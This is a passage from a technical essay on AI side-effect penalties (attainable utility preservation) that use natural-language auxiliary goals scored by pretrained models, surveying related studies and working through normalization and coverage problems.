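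A designer who used the training setup of Baumli and colleagues for AUP would have to change when episodes end. In their setup, an episode ends as soon as the reward model detects success. If the vase is already on the table, the goal counts as achieved after a single step, and an action that will topple the vase a minute later does not affect the reward. For AUP, the reward has to continue for as long as the goal sentence stays true.

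Once the agent has its estimates, it computes $Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ for each goal. Other researchers have reused this step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, uses the difference to measure the side effects an agent expects from an action.

Slow effects are harder to catch because the agent has to predict them. The version of AUP that left the off switch alone looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its gridworld. Nobody has a perfect model of a home. A language model could write an approximate one, but Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, found that models written this way often differ from what the person describing the situation had in mind. They had five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write formal models of nine simple games. Of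 135 attempts, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those matched the reference version exactly. Some mismatches may be harmless, since the comparison also counts differences in how finely a model divides a situation into states. Omissions would matter more for AUP because, as Djaffal and colleagues point out, measures of this kind require a model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences. If the agent's model doesn't include the possibility of the vase falling, the agent will compute a penalty of zero for knocking it over.

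The remaining steps are to normalize the penalty and weight it against the task reward.

### Matching a sentence, judging an action and keeping a goal attainable

Several published safety methods also use scores from pretrained models and are easily mistaken for AUP. Some measure how well the current state matches a sentence, and others have a model judge the action. AUP instead measures how well the agent could still achieve the auxiliary goal.

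The match between the current state and a goal can change sharply while the goal's attainable value barely changes, and vice versa. Suppose the goal is "the vase is standing on the table", with a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the sentence true and a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot lifts the vase to wipe under it, the match drops from 1 to 0, but the attainable value drops only from 100 to 99, because the robot can put the vase back on the next step. Now suppose the vase is on the floor while the robot cleans the table, and the robot drives over it and breaks it. The sentence is false before and after, so the match stays at 0, but the attainable value falls from about 98 to 0. A model that judges the action by its description, "drive forward", would also have no basis for a penalty.

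*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) presents VLM-Safe-RL, a system that trains simulated cars to drive without hitting things. A frozen CLIP model compares each camera image with four descriptions of danger, along the lines of "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The danger score is the average similarity, shifted and halved so that it lies between 0 and 1.

The usual method in this setting gives the agent a budget for collisions and a penalty weight $w$ that rises when the agent exceeds the budget. By then the car has already crashed. To make the weight rise sooner, Tetteh and Fleming added the danger score to its update:

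$$w \leftarrow w + \eta_1(J_C - d) + \eta_2(\bar c - c_0)$$

Here $J_C$ is the collision cost per episode, $d$ is the budget of 25, $\bar c$ is the average danger score and $c_0$ is a threshold of 0.5. The step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ were 0.035 and 0.01. The car also received a small bonus for images that CLIP matched to favorable descriptions. In the full version, a confidence gate weakened both signals when neither set of descriptions was a clearly better match for the image.

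On the hardest racetrack, which has eight concrete barricades, the usual method without CLIP had an average cost of 55.8 and a return of 0.7, so the car hardly raced. With the CLIP signals, the cost was 40.2 and the return 63.8. Adding the gate lowered the cost to 22.5 and kept it within the budget in four of five runs, but halved the return to 31.8. In a separate comparison with three runs, the full system had an average cost of 30.5, over the budget.

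The returns are hard to interpret because they may include the CLIP bonus. The bonus adds a tenth of a CLIP score at every step, and after the shift any positive similarity gives a score above 0.5, so the bonus alone adds more than 50 points over 1,000 steps. If the reported return includes it, most of the 63.8 may come from the bonus rather than from driving, and the gate would lower the return just by shrinking the bonus. The collision costs don't have this problem.

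Tetteh and Fleming also trained cars in a traffic simulator and tested them in scenes the cars had not seen. In medium traffic, the share of episodes with a cost of more than four times the budget fell from 41% to 26%. It rose from 30% to 35% in easy traffic and fell from 33% to 31% in hard traffic, but both differences could be due to chance. They think the front camera gives too little warning in easy traffic because it rarely shows a collision coming. In hard traffic, they attribute the result to the penalty weight, which ended between 0.10 and 0.93 across runs. On the racetrack, they replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a generative model about 80 times larger. The cost did not improve, and the return fell from 48.4 to 8.2.

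Including the danger score in the weight update seems to have made little difference. The cost on the racetrack was 40.7 without it and 40.2 with it. This is probably because, in the update formula, an average score of 0.60 raises the weight by 0.001 per update, while a cost of 10 over the budget raises it by 0.35. Most of the score is also a constant that any road scene would produce. In hard traffic it averaged about 0.60 in all five runs, including one where 55% of test episodes went more than four times over the budget.

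Even a perfect danger score would differ from AUP, because someone still has to list the forbidden outcomes in advance. The score also penalizes the car for a dangerous scene even if another driver created it, because it doesn't compare the scene with what would have happened if the car had done nothing.

An early example of judging actions comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* They took 25 text adventure games, mostly from the 1980s, and had a team spend six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code to mark every place where the player can do something morally good or bad. These marks were only for evaluation. During play, the agent relied on RoBERTa, a language model trained on examples of everyday right and wrong. RoBERTa received each possible action as a short sentence beginning with "I" and returned a score $f(a)$ for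 how immoral it was. If the score exceeded a threshold $\theta$, the action lost 10 points of value:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[f(a) > \theta\right]$$

A ten-point penalty is so large in these games that it amounts to a ban. The agent's immorality score, which adds up the severity of its harmful acts in an episode, fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The agent still earned about the same share of the available points, 3.6% instead of 3.7%. The immorality score fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for half of the average drop.

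When Hendrycks and colleagues used the games' own annotations in place of RoBERTa, the immorality score fell to 0.13, so the ban itself worked and most of the remaining harm came from RoBERTa's mistakes. RoBERTa was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test of moral judgment, and current models would surely do better. But a better model would still have only the sentence to judge from, and "I open the valve" may describe flooding a room or draining one. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that a penalty applied after the action can account for its consequences, although in their test the immorality score was higher with this version, at 2.15.

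Later studies also use judgments of actions. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024) tested whether a language model could replace a human observer who flags harmful actions, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) steered agents in text games after training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is closer to AUP. It keeps AUP's sum of differences from a cautious default action but replaces the attainable values with arbitrary scores, such as those of smaller models.

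Methods that judge actions have the practical advantage of not requiring a learned value function, but they need a model that can distinguish good actions from bad ones. AUP needs only a model that can classify a sentence as true or false, because it uses the attainable values to measure what the agent can no longer achieve after an action.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, and Turner and colleagues didn't want the penalty to depend on it. In 2019 they therefore divided the penalty by the total attainable value under the no-op:

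$$\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Raw similarities can make the penalty too small. Suppose there is only one goal, and CLIP gives the intact vase a similarity of 0.30 and the broken vase 0.22. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of $r$ at every step adds up to $100r$. The attainable value is then 30 if the robot does nothing and 22 if it breaks the vase, so the penalty is 8/30, or 0.27. With a true reward of 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, the values are 100 and 0, and the penalty is 1, about four times as large.

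The cause is a constant offset. Let $R$ be the true reward and suppose the text score is $cR + b$, where $c$ is positive. In the example, $c$ is 0.08 and $b$ is 0.22. Turner and colleagues showed that the attainable value becomes $cQ + b/(1-\gamma)$. The offset is the same for every action, so it cancels in the difference, but it remains in the divisor:

$$\frac{c\left|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)\right|}{c\,Q(s,\varnothing)+b/(1-\gamma)} = \frac{8}{8+22}$$

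Without the offset, $c$ would cancel too and the penalty would be 1. The penalty gets weaker as the offset grows relative to the range of the scores. If the broken vase scored 0.28, the penalty would be 0.07.

Other ways of scoring a sentence cause different problems. The table applies several of them to the same vase.

| Auxiliary reward | Value under the no-op | Value after breaking the vase | Absolute difference | Difference divided by no-op value |
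|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: 1 or 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Similarity: 0.30 or 0.22 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Similarity minus the starting score | 0 | −8 | 8 | undefined |
| Change in similarity at each step | 0 | −0.08 | 0.08 | undefined |
| Log-probability of "True": −1.68 or −5.04 | −168 | −504 | 336 | −2 |
| Similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Subtracting the starting score is a simplified form of a reward in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023). That reward compares each image with the first image of the episode, and the goal with a sentence of opposite meaning, such as "open microwave" with "close microwave". Subtracting the starting score removes the offset, but an unchanged room then scores zero, so the penalty would have to be divided by zero. *From Goal-Conditioned to Language-Conditioned Agents via Vision-Language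 Models* rewards the change in score from one step to the next, so a vase that stays where it is also scores zero. This reward also counts a drop in score only once instead of at every later step, which shrinks the difference from 8 to 0.08.

*TOPReward* uses the logarithm of the probability of "True", which is always negative. Dividing by a negative value turns the penalty into a bonus, so the robot would gain $2\lambda$ for breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues therefore allowed this divisor only for positive rewards. Using the probability itself avoids the problem.

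A designer could also leave out the division, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife. The offset then disappears, but the factor $c$ remains. With a single goal, a weight 12.5 times as large corrects this by turning a difference of 8 back into 100, but a single weight can't correct two goals whose scores differ by different amounts. Suppose "the door is closed" scores 0.25 for a closed door and 0.23 for an open one. Losing the ability to close the door then changes the attainable value by 2, while losing the vase changes it by 8. The vase counts four times as much as the door only because CLIP's scores for it are further apart.

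The repair is to rescale each goal separately before learning its attainable values:

$$\tilde R_i(s) = \frac{R_i(s)-\text{low}_i}{\text{high}_i-\text{low}_i}$$

Here $\text{high}_i$ is a typical score when the sentence is true and $\text{low}_i$ is a typical score when it is false. For the vase these are 0.30 and 0.22, so the rescaled score is 1 for the intact vase and 0 for the broken one, and the penalty is the same as with the true reward. The door's rescaled score also runs from 0 to 1. The yes-or-no reward of Baumli and colleagues has the same range, but it depends entirely on the threshold.

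Rescaling requires examples of both outcomes. If a program used the highest and lowest scores from a robot's first day in a tidy room, the vase sentence's score might range only from 0.295 to 0.305 as the light changed. Rescaling would stretch this small variation over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the first broken vase would score −7.5. The designer therefore needs at least a few images in which each sentence is false. A simulator or an image generator can supply them without breaking real objects.

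Turner and colleagues suggested another divisor, the penalty of some mild action. Offsets cancel within both this divisor and the numerator, and a factor $c$ shared by all goals cancels when one is divided by the other. But text-scored goals have different factors, which don't cancel because the goals are summed before the division. Dividing each goal's term by the mild action's penalty for that goal would fix this, except when the mild action doesn't affect the goal and the divisor is zero.

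The offset doesn't cancel in the difference when an action ends the episode or shuts the agent down, because all reward then stops, including the constant part. In the single-vase example with raw similarities, ending the episode takes the attainable value from 30 to 0, for a penalty of 1, while the penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.27. If delivering the box earns 1 point and ends the episode, the weight must be below 1, as in the 2019 gridworlds, so the weighted penalty for the vase stays below 0.27. With rescaled scores, it could come close to 1.

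The weight $\lambda$ still has to be chosen after rescaling. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does its job, so that the first sign of a badly chosen weight is a robot that does nothing. The right value also depends on the number of goals. If twenty sentences are true of a room and only one mentions the vase, breaking the vase gives a normalized penalty of 0.05, and each additional sentence unrelated to the vase makes the penalty smaller.

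## Whether human concepts cover more of what people care about

Writing auxiliary goals in ordinary language takes extra work, because someone has to choose the sentences and a pretrained model has to score them. The extra work is worthwhile only if goals that are meaningful to people give a better penalty than meaningless ones. Turner and colleagues tested AUP with meaningless goals, and it worked surprisingly well.

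### Penalties from goals without meaning

In their 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues made each auxiliary reward by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. In one test, a crate stands between the agent and its destination, and the shortest path pushes the crate into a corner where the agent can't get it out. In another, the shortest path runs into a person walking back and forth. The researchers subtracted 2 points for each side effect from a score that the agent never saw. An ordinary agent caused both side effects, while the AUP agent avoided them. In the crate test, about five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

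Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, they argued, it would take an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

A simplified calculation shows why so few goals can be enough. Suppose the agent can reach 100 states, and wedging the crate in the corner leaves only 20 of them reachable. For a random reward, the best plan is to go to the highest-scoring state and stay there. That state has a 20% chance of remaining reachable, so the chance that the best states for five random goals all remain reachable is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000.

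The same calculation suggests that random goals work less well in a large world. The highest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is $n/(n+1)$ on average. Going from 100 reachable states to 20 therefore lowers the best available reward from 0.990 to 0.952 per step, a loss that adds up to 9.5 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996. With a billion reachable states, losing half of them lowers the best reward by about a billionth. Nearly half of all random goals would still lose their best state, but the penalty would be far too small to change what the agent does. By contrast, the reward for "the vase is standing on the table" falls from 1 to 0 when the vase breaks, however large the world is.

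Turner and colleagues gave up purely random rewards in SafeLife because the game has billions of states, and an agent would need far too much experience to learn the attainable value of each reward. They instead used an encoder that reduces a picture of the game to one number. A second network had to roughly reconstruct the picture from that number, so the number reflected something about the game, but nobody chose which feature it reflected.

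In SafeLife, the agent had to build patterns of gray cells in marked places or remove red cells. Its task reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds 4 to the score. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

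| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Higher (111%) |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a single goal that nobody chose, although Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. They also tried an even less meaningful goal, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture of the game. With this goal, AUP did not reduce side effects when the agent removed red cells, but it cut them by 48% when new cells appeared at random. The encoder's advantage suggests that some structure in the goal helps, even if nobody designed it. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since the penalty weight stayed at 0.001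 for the random sum and rose to 0.1 for the encoder.

Adding goals made AUP's results in SafeLife worse. It did poorly with four or eight goals, whereas in the gridworlds more goals had reduced side effects. Turner and colleagues were surprised by this and did not explain it. One likely reason is that the encoder produced only one number by default, so each extra goal was that same number, at most multiplied by a constant, with its own separately trained value network. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of adding goals that concern different things.

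Turner and colleagues suggested that one goal was enough because destroying a pattern lowers the attainable values of many goals, so the loss will show up in the attainable value of almost any single goal. They also suspected that the penalty made the task itself easier to learn, since the penalized agent sometimes earned more reward than the unpenalized one. If so, part of the improvement may not come from measuring side effects.

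The agent earned less reward as the number of different training levels grew, perhaps because the encoder can't describe so many levels with one number. This favors pretrained models whether or not their concepts are human, because they have been trained on far more scenes than an encoder trained from scratch for the task.

None of these experiments included goals that a person had chosen. In 2019, Turner and colleagues speculated that a few goals related to the agent's work would be enough when the agent can't see its whole surroundings. They imagined training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using the attainable values from those tasks to restrain it in a more ambitious job. They did not test this, so the claim that human concepts would do better than random ones is still supported only by argument.

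### The argument for human concepts

The argument needs four premises:

1. People can name most of what they value in their surroundings.
2. Pretrained models apply those names to the same things as people do.
3. The list of auxiliary goals includes the names that matter.
4. An agent that keeps each named goal attainable also keeps attainable what the designers really want.

If all four premises are true, a penalty on changes to the attainable values of the named goals will protect what people care about. The argument for using random goals doesn't depend on the first three premises, because random goals have no names to get wrong or leave out, but it does depend on something like the last one.

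### Naming what people value

People have words for vases, clean floors, closed doors and sleeping cats, so the first premise is plausible for objects and their condition, but less plausible for rules of conduct. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) points out that many safety requirements are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a restricted zone, and that a prohibition does not specify a goal.

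A designer can rewrite a prohibition as a description of a state, but AUP may then barely penalize violations. For example, the goal "the robot is outside the bedroom" could have a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99. Its attainable value is 100 if the robot stays out and about 98 if the robot spends the next two steps inside and then leaves. The penalty for entering is small because the robot can easily leave, but the person in the bedroom has still lost some privacy.

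A sentence about the past would avoid this problem. Once "nobody has read the diary" becomes false, it stays false, so its attainable value drops to 0. But a closed diary looks the same on camera whether or not someone has read it. Sentences about lasting, visible conditions therefore make better auxiliary goals than sentences about how the robot should behave.

Prohibitions also tend to contain a "not", which models may ignore. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* found that, in its simulated scene, negating an instruction had no detectable effect on which task OpenVLA carried out. OpenVLA turns images and instructions into robot actions, so this is only indirect evidence about models that score images.

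### Whether models group things as people do

Researchers usually test the second premise by asking people and models which things are most alike. The results depend heavily on the question and on the type of model.

CLIP does badly in the most recent of these tests. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair's items were more similar. Each pair was two words, two images or one of each. The researchers checked whether the cosine similarities of twelve embedding models favored the same pair. Guessing would agree with people half the time. On comparisons between images and words, the four CLIP models and a similar model called SigLIP agreed with people in 51.5% to 56.1% of cases. On comparisons between two images, they reached 58.5% to 63.5%. The best text-only model reached 69% on words alone.

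However, the people hardly agreed with one another either. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they made the same choice 52.8% of the time. Most of these were probably comparisons between images and words, since Li and colleagues had 917 answers for 672 of those and about nine or ten for each of the others. The low scores may therefore reflect the question more than the models. The researchers had paired the words at random, and there may be no right answer to which of two unrelated pairs is more alike. An auxiliary goal requires a much easier judgment, such as whether a picture shows a whole vase or a heap of pieces.

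Models match human judgments better when people have clearer opinions. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), text embeddings from a model called Ada agreed with human votes 83.6% of the time on which descriptions were similar, compared with 64.8% for CLIP's text embeddings. A version of CLIP fine-tuned for the study reached 71.1% on images. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared descriptions of whole scenes. On average, the cosine similarities of GPT's and Gemini's text embeddings correlated better with 20 people's ratings than those ratings did with one another.

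Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, examined which concepts models represent as people do. They asked 77 language models questions such as "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" about 128 everyday objects and animals. They used each model's 35,000 answers to place the concepts in a 30-dimensional space, with concepts the model judged similar close together. They then rotated, shifted and scaled this space to match one built from the judgments of more than 12,000 people, and measured how much of the human arrangement it reproduced.

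The match was better for concrete concepts and typical members of a category, and worse for words with several meanings. It was also better for furniture and containers than for animals and food. If this carries over to auxiliary goals, a sentence about the vase is a safer choice than one about the cat, even though most people care more about the cat.

Training a model to follow instructions improved its match with people more than anything else Studdiford and colleagues examined. Training on images as well as text did not improve the match, and seemed to make it slightly worse after they accounted for other differences between the models, though they had few models trained on images to compare. Greater ability didn't guarantee a better match, since some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did despite scoring much lower on standard tests.

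These studies support the second premise for text models and ordinary objects, and give weaker support for CLIP. This favors describing the camera image in words and comparing the description with the goal, provided that the description is right. But a penalty also has to distinguish damaged objects from intact ones, and a model that agrees with people about similarity may not do this. It can place a cracked vase close to other vases and far from tractors, as people do, and still give it nearly the same score as a whole one.

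### Whether the list includes what matters

One answer to the danger of leaving something out is to use an enormous list. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed to describe the world by millions or even billions of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI compares the world in which it is switched on, $X$, with the world in which it never was, $\neg X$. If $V$ stands for the values of all the variables together, the penalty is

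$$R = \max_{v}\left|P(V=v\mid X) - P(V=v\mid \neg X)\right|$$

which is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The AI then maximizes its task's utility minus $R$ times a weight.

The idea is that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing at least some of a large set of unrelated variables. The set can therefore include variables nobody cares about, such as the brightness of the South Pole. The definitions don't have to be exact either. A variable for the stock exchange could be the signal on a particular wire, because that signal would also change if the exchange closed.

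This proposal relies on the number and variety of its variables instead of their importance, and it targets world-scale changes. A robot that breaks a vase does not affect a variable about Jupiter's moon Io, for example. With only twenty sentences about a living room, each sentence has to be about something that matters.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested a version closer to human concepts. An AI would select a large set of utility functions likely to include everything people care about, and designers would add others in case of gaps. The penalty would be the largest expected difference that switching on the AI makes to any of them. This resembles asking a language model to write the auxiliary goals, with a maximum in place of AUP's average. Extra goals dilute the penalty for breaking the vase under an average, but not under a maximum. However, with a maximum, one inaccurately scored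 sentence could set the whole penalty.

The objection remains that a list of goals is the designer's list of harms in another form. Armstrong and Levinstein described how lists of harms keep growing. A designer forbids the AI to kill anyone, then to imprison anyone, then to take away people's happiness or free will, and has to add more as the AI becomes more capable. They also warned that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. A language model can write a longer list than a person, but it can also leave things out, as when Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe.

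The best reply to this objection is that a goal also registers damage to whatever the agent needs to achieve it, such as its own arm. Suppose each goal has a 5% chance of being affected by any given harm, independently of the others. The share of harms that affect at least one of $n$ goals is then

$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

which is 64% for twenty goals and 95% for sixty.

The goals on a real list are not independent. Someone who writes twenty sentences while looking around a living room may mention the furniture many times and leave out the medicine in the fridge. Suppose half of all harms have a 10% chance of affecting each goal, and the other half can't affect any of them. The average chance is still 5%, but twenty goals now cover 44% of harms and sixty goals cover just under 50%. Adding more goals of the same kind can't raise the figure above 50%. The variety of the goals therefore matters more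 than their number, and the designer can't judge the variety from the list alone, because the missing subjects aren't on it.

A goal that is a random function of the whole state, by contrast, depends a little on everything, including the medicine, but may depend on each thing too weakly to matter. A designer could use sentences for the things people can name and random or learned functions for the rest.

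### When every goal stays attainable but the combination does not

Even a complete list may not be enough, because people often want a combination of things. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues, though, that simple goals can often stand in for complex ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can later do a task that requires both.

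This works for the vases because each vase has its own goal. It fails when two goals draw on the same supply. Suppose a room has two identical tokens and two slots, A and B. One auxiliary goal is "there is a token in slot A" and the other is "there is a token in slot B". The designers want both slots filled but haven't said so. The agent burns one token to save a little time on its current task.

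Either slot can still be filled with the remaining token, so both auxiliary goals stay attainable, but the agent can no longer fill both slots. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five steps to carry a token to a slot, the attainable values are:

| Goal | If the agent waits | After burning a token |
|---|---|---|
| A token in slot A | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| A token in slot B | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| A token in each slot | 90.4 | 0 |

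The AUP penalty for burning the token is therefore zero, even though the agent has destroyed everything the designers wanted. The same thing happens with a bag of flour that is enough for either bread or a cake, and with money, battery charge and free time.

Mathematically, the attainable value of a sum of rewards can be lower than the sum of their attainable values:

$$V_{R_A+R_B}(s)\;\le\;V_{R_A}(s)+V_{R_B}(s)$$

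Each value on the right assumes that the agent pursues only one goal, while the value on the left requires a single plan that serves both. If each filled slot earns 1 point per step, so that one filled slot half satisfies the designers, the attainable value falls from 185.5 before the burning to 95.1 after it, while the right-hand side stays at 190.2. AUP keeps the right-hand side from changing, but the right-hand side is only an upper limit on what the designers can get.

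Adding the goal "there is a token in each slot" solves the problem in this example, but in general there are too many combinations of goals to list. Twenty goals form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. It is more practical to write goals about the shared supply itself, such as "there are two tokens on the table". Burning a token reduces that goal's attainable value from 100 to 0. This approach still requires someone to notice that the tokens are a shared supply.

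Unnamed goals cover combinations better here than a short list of sentences, which includes a combination only if its writer thought of it. Krakovna and colleagues define each future task as reaching one complete state of the gridworld, so the tasks for this room would include states in which both slots are full. A random reward over complete states also depends on combinations.

### The agent's ability, people's ability and the state of the world

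Another weakness of the last premise is that AUP measures what the agent can do, not what people can do or whether things are in good order. The table gives four hypothetical cases.

| What the robot does | What the robot can still do | What people can still do | State of the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | Less | Less | Worse |
| Keeps the only key to the workshop | The same | Less | Hardly changed |
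| Leaves the front door open all night | The same | The same | Worse |
| Wears out its own gripper | Less | The same | Hardly changed |

AUP with goals about the home would penalize the robot for the broken vase and the worn gripper, but not for the key or the open door.

The method of Krakovna and colleagues also measures the agent's own ability. They reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to complete a future task it doesn't know yet. A task that takes $N$ steps is worth $\gamma^N$, and the extra reward averages this value over possible tasks.

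By itself, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a person who will eat it. Many future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent took it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues ran an imaginary second agent that had done nothing during the current task. The real agent earns a future task's reward only once both agents have completed the task. In a world without randomness, the task is then worth

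$$\min\left(\gamma^{N},\,\gamma^{N'}\right)$$

where $N'$ is the number of steps the second agent needs. If doing nothing would have left the task impossible, the agent gains nothing by keeping it possible. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone and also avoided the side effects in the three other tests where exact calculation was feasible.

The exact method ran out of memory in the largest test, but a neural network that took the goal state as an input could handle it. A network could take a sentence as an input in the same way. The goal-state network was less reliable than the exact method, though. Its agents hit a vase in about 12% of episodes, and in the largest test they caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

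Krakovna and colleagues treated every possible state as a future task and gave each the same weight. For later work, they suggested learning from human feedback which tasks people are likely to want. Human concepts would then determine how much each task counts, but the tasks could still be complete states.

They also described a harm that AUP can miss even with an auxiliary goal about the object that breaks. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A version of AUP that looks ahead penalizes the agent for opening the door, because waiting afterward would lead to a broken vase. Once the door is open, AUP compares the agent's actions with doing nothing from that moment on, and the vase would break in that case too, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing with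 a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, but that comparison can lead a robot to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measured other people's ability directly. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an additional reward

$$\gamma\,\alpha\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

where each $V$ is a guess at how much others could achieve from that state, $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right, and $\alpha$ sets how much the agent cares.

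In their main example, agents make boxes in a factory that requires a key, and there is only one key. An agent that maximizes only its own reward makes its box and leaves with the key, so the next agent can't make a box. Even with a small $\alpha$, the first agent returns the key on its way out. With a larger $\alpha$, it leaves the key where the next agent will come in and carries extra wood to the factory for that agent.

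In a second version, both agents work at the same time and the second follows a fixed plan. If the first agent disregards the second, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point, to −25, and raises the second's by 90, to −33.

AUP would not make the agent return the key. As long as the agent holds the key, it can enter the factory at any time, so its attainable values don't fall. When it leaves for good, its attainable values drop to zero whether or not it returned the key, so the penalty is the same.

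Writing the goals in ordinary language doesn't fix this, because AUP still measures the agent's ability to achieve them. If the goal is "the key is hanging by the entrance", an agent holding the key can hang it up at any time, so keeping the key barely changes the goal's attainable value.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not address where their approach would get its guesses about other people's abilities. They also noted that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent might avoid finishing its task so that it never has to face the consequences for others. A language model could perhaps supply some of the guesses, since it can describe what the people in a house are likely to want to do the next day. This would use human concepts differently from scoring the state of a room, and it would require a model of what people can do as well as what they want.

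Auxiliary goals about what people can do would still not penalize a robot for leaving the front door open. Anyone in the house could close it, so nobody has lost any ability, but the house gets cold and the cat may get out. A direct penalty on the state of the room would penalize this, but it would also penalize the robot for lifting a vase to wipe under it.

### How to measure coverage

An experiment could settle much of this argument, because coverage is measurable. It is the share of harmful changes that noticeably move at least one auxiliary goal's attainable value. If $H$ is a set of harmful changes and $\Delta_i(h)$ is the difference that change $h$ makes to the attainable value of goal $i$, compared with doing nothing, then

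$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of } h \in H \text{ with } \max_i|\Delta_i(h)| > \delta}{\text{number of changes in } H}$$

The false-alarm rate is the same fraction for a set of harmless changes. A false alarm differs from a false positive, which is a high score for a state that doesn't meet the goal. Wearing out a gripper can cause a false alarm even if every score is correct.

The threshold $\delta$ should be based on how much a goal's attainable value must change to alter the agent's behavior. In the example where a robot can save two steps by smashing through a vase, it loses 0.19 points by going around. With four goals and a penalty weight of 0.5, a single goal's attainable value must change by more than $0.19 \times 4/0.5$, or about 1.5, for going around to be the better choice. With twenty goals, it must change by more than 7.6.

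Coverage and false-alarm rate are hard to interpret separately. Suppose people have sorted 200 changes in a house into 50 harmful and 150 harmless ones. Twenty written goals register 35 of the harmful changes and 15 of the harmless ones, for a coverage of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Twenty random goals register 45 and 90, for a coverage of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 60%, so a penalty based on them would discourage a robot from making most harmless changes. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would raise the threshold for the random goals until their false-alarm rate was also 10%, then compare coverage.

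Existing tests can't show this difference because each counts only one or two kinds of harm. In SafeLife, only changes to the green cells count as side effects, so the goal "the green patterns are undisturbed" would look perfect. In a useful test, people who had not seen the auxiliary goals would choose the harmful changes. Otherwise, the same person could leave the medicine out of both the goals and the test.

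Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to decide how harmful each change is. Turner describes side effects as part of a game in which a person tells the AI its real objective only after some time has passed. Until then, the AI's best strategy is to act so that it will do well on average over the objectives the person might plausibly name. An action's harm is the average loss over those objectives. For a household, the experimenter could ask many people what they might want from the robot next week. Including requests that combine several things would make burning a token count as a loss. This method measures only what the agent can do for people, so changes like the missing key would need separate judgments of what people can do for themselves.

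The experimenter should first take the rewards for each sentence from the simulator's records, which show exactly whether the vase is on the table. Any harm that the penalty fails to register at this stage is due to the choice of goals or to AUP itself. Repeating the test with a pretrained model's scores would then show how much scoring errors reduce coverage.

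## How text-scored rewards go wrong

The score for a sentence can be too high or too low. A broken vase that scores like a whole one is a false positive, and a whole vase that scores low in poor light is a false negative. The examples in the table are hypothetical, but each shows a cause of error that researchers have run into.

| Cause | Goal | Situation that may get the wrong score |
|---|---|---|
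| Similar wording or appearance | "The red vase is on the table" | Only the blue vase is on the table |
| Neglect of negation | "There is no glass on the floor" | Glass lies on the floor |
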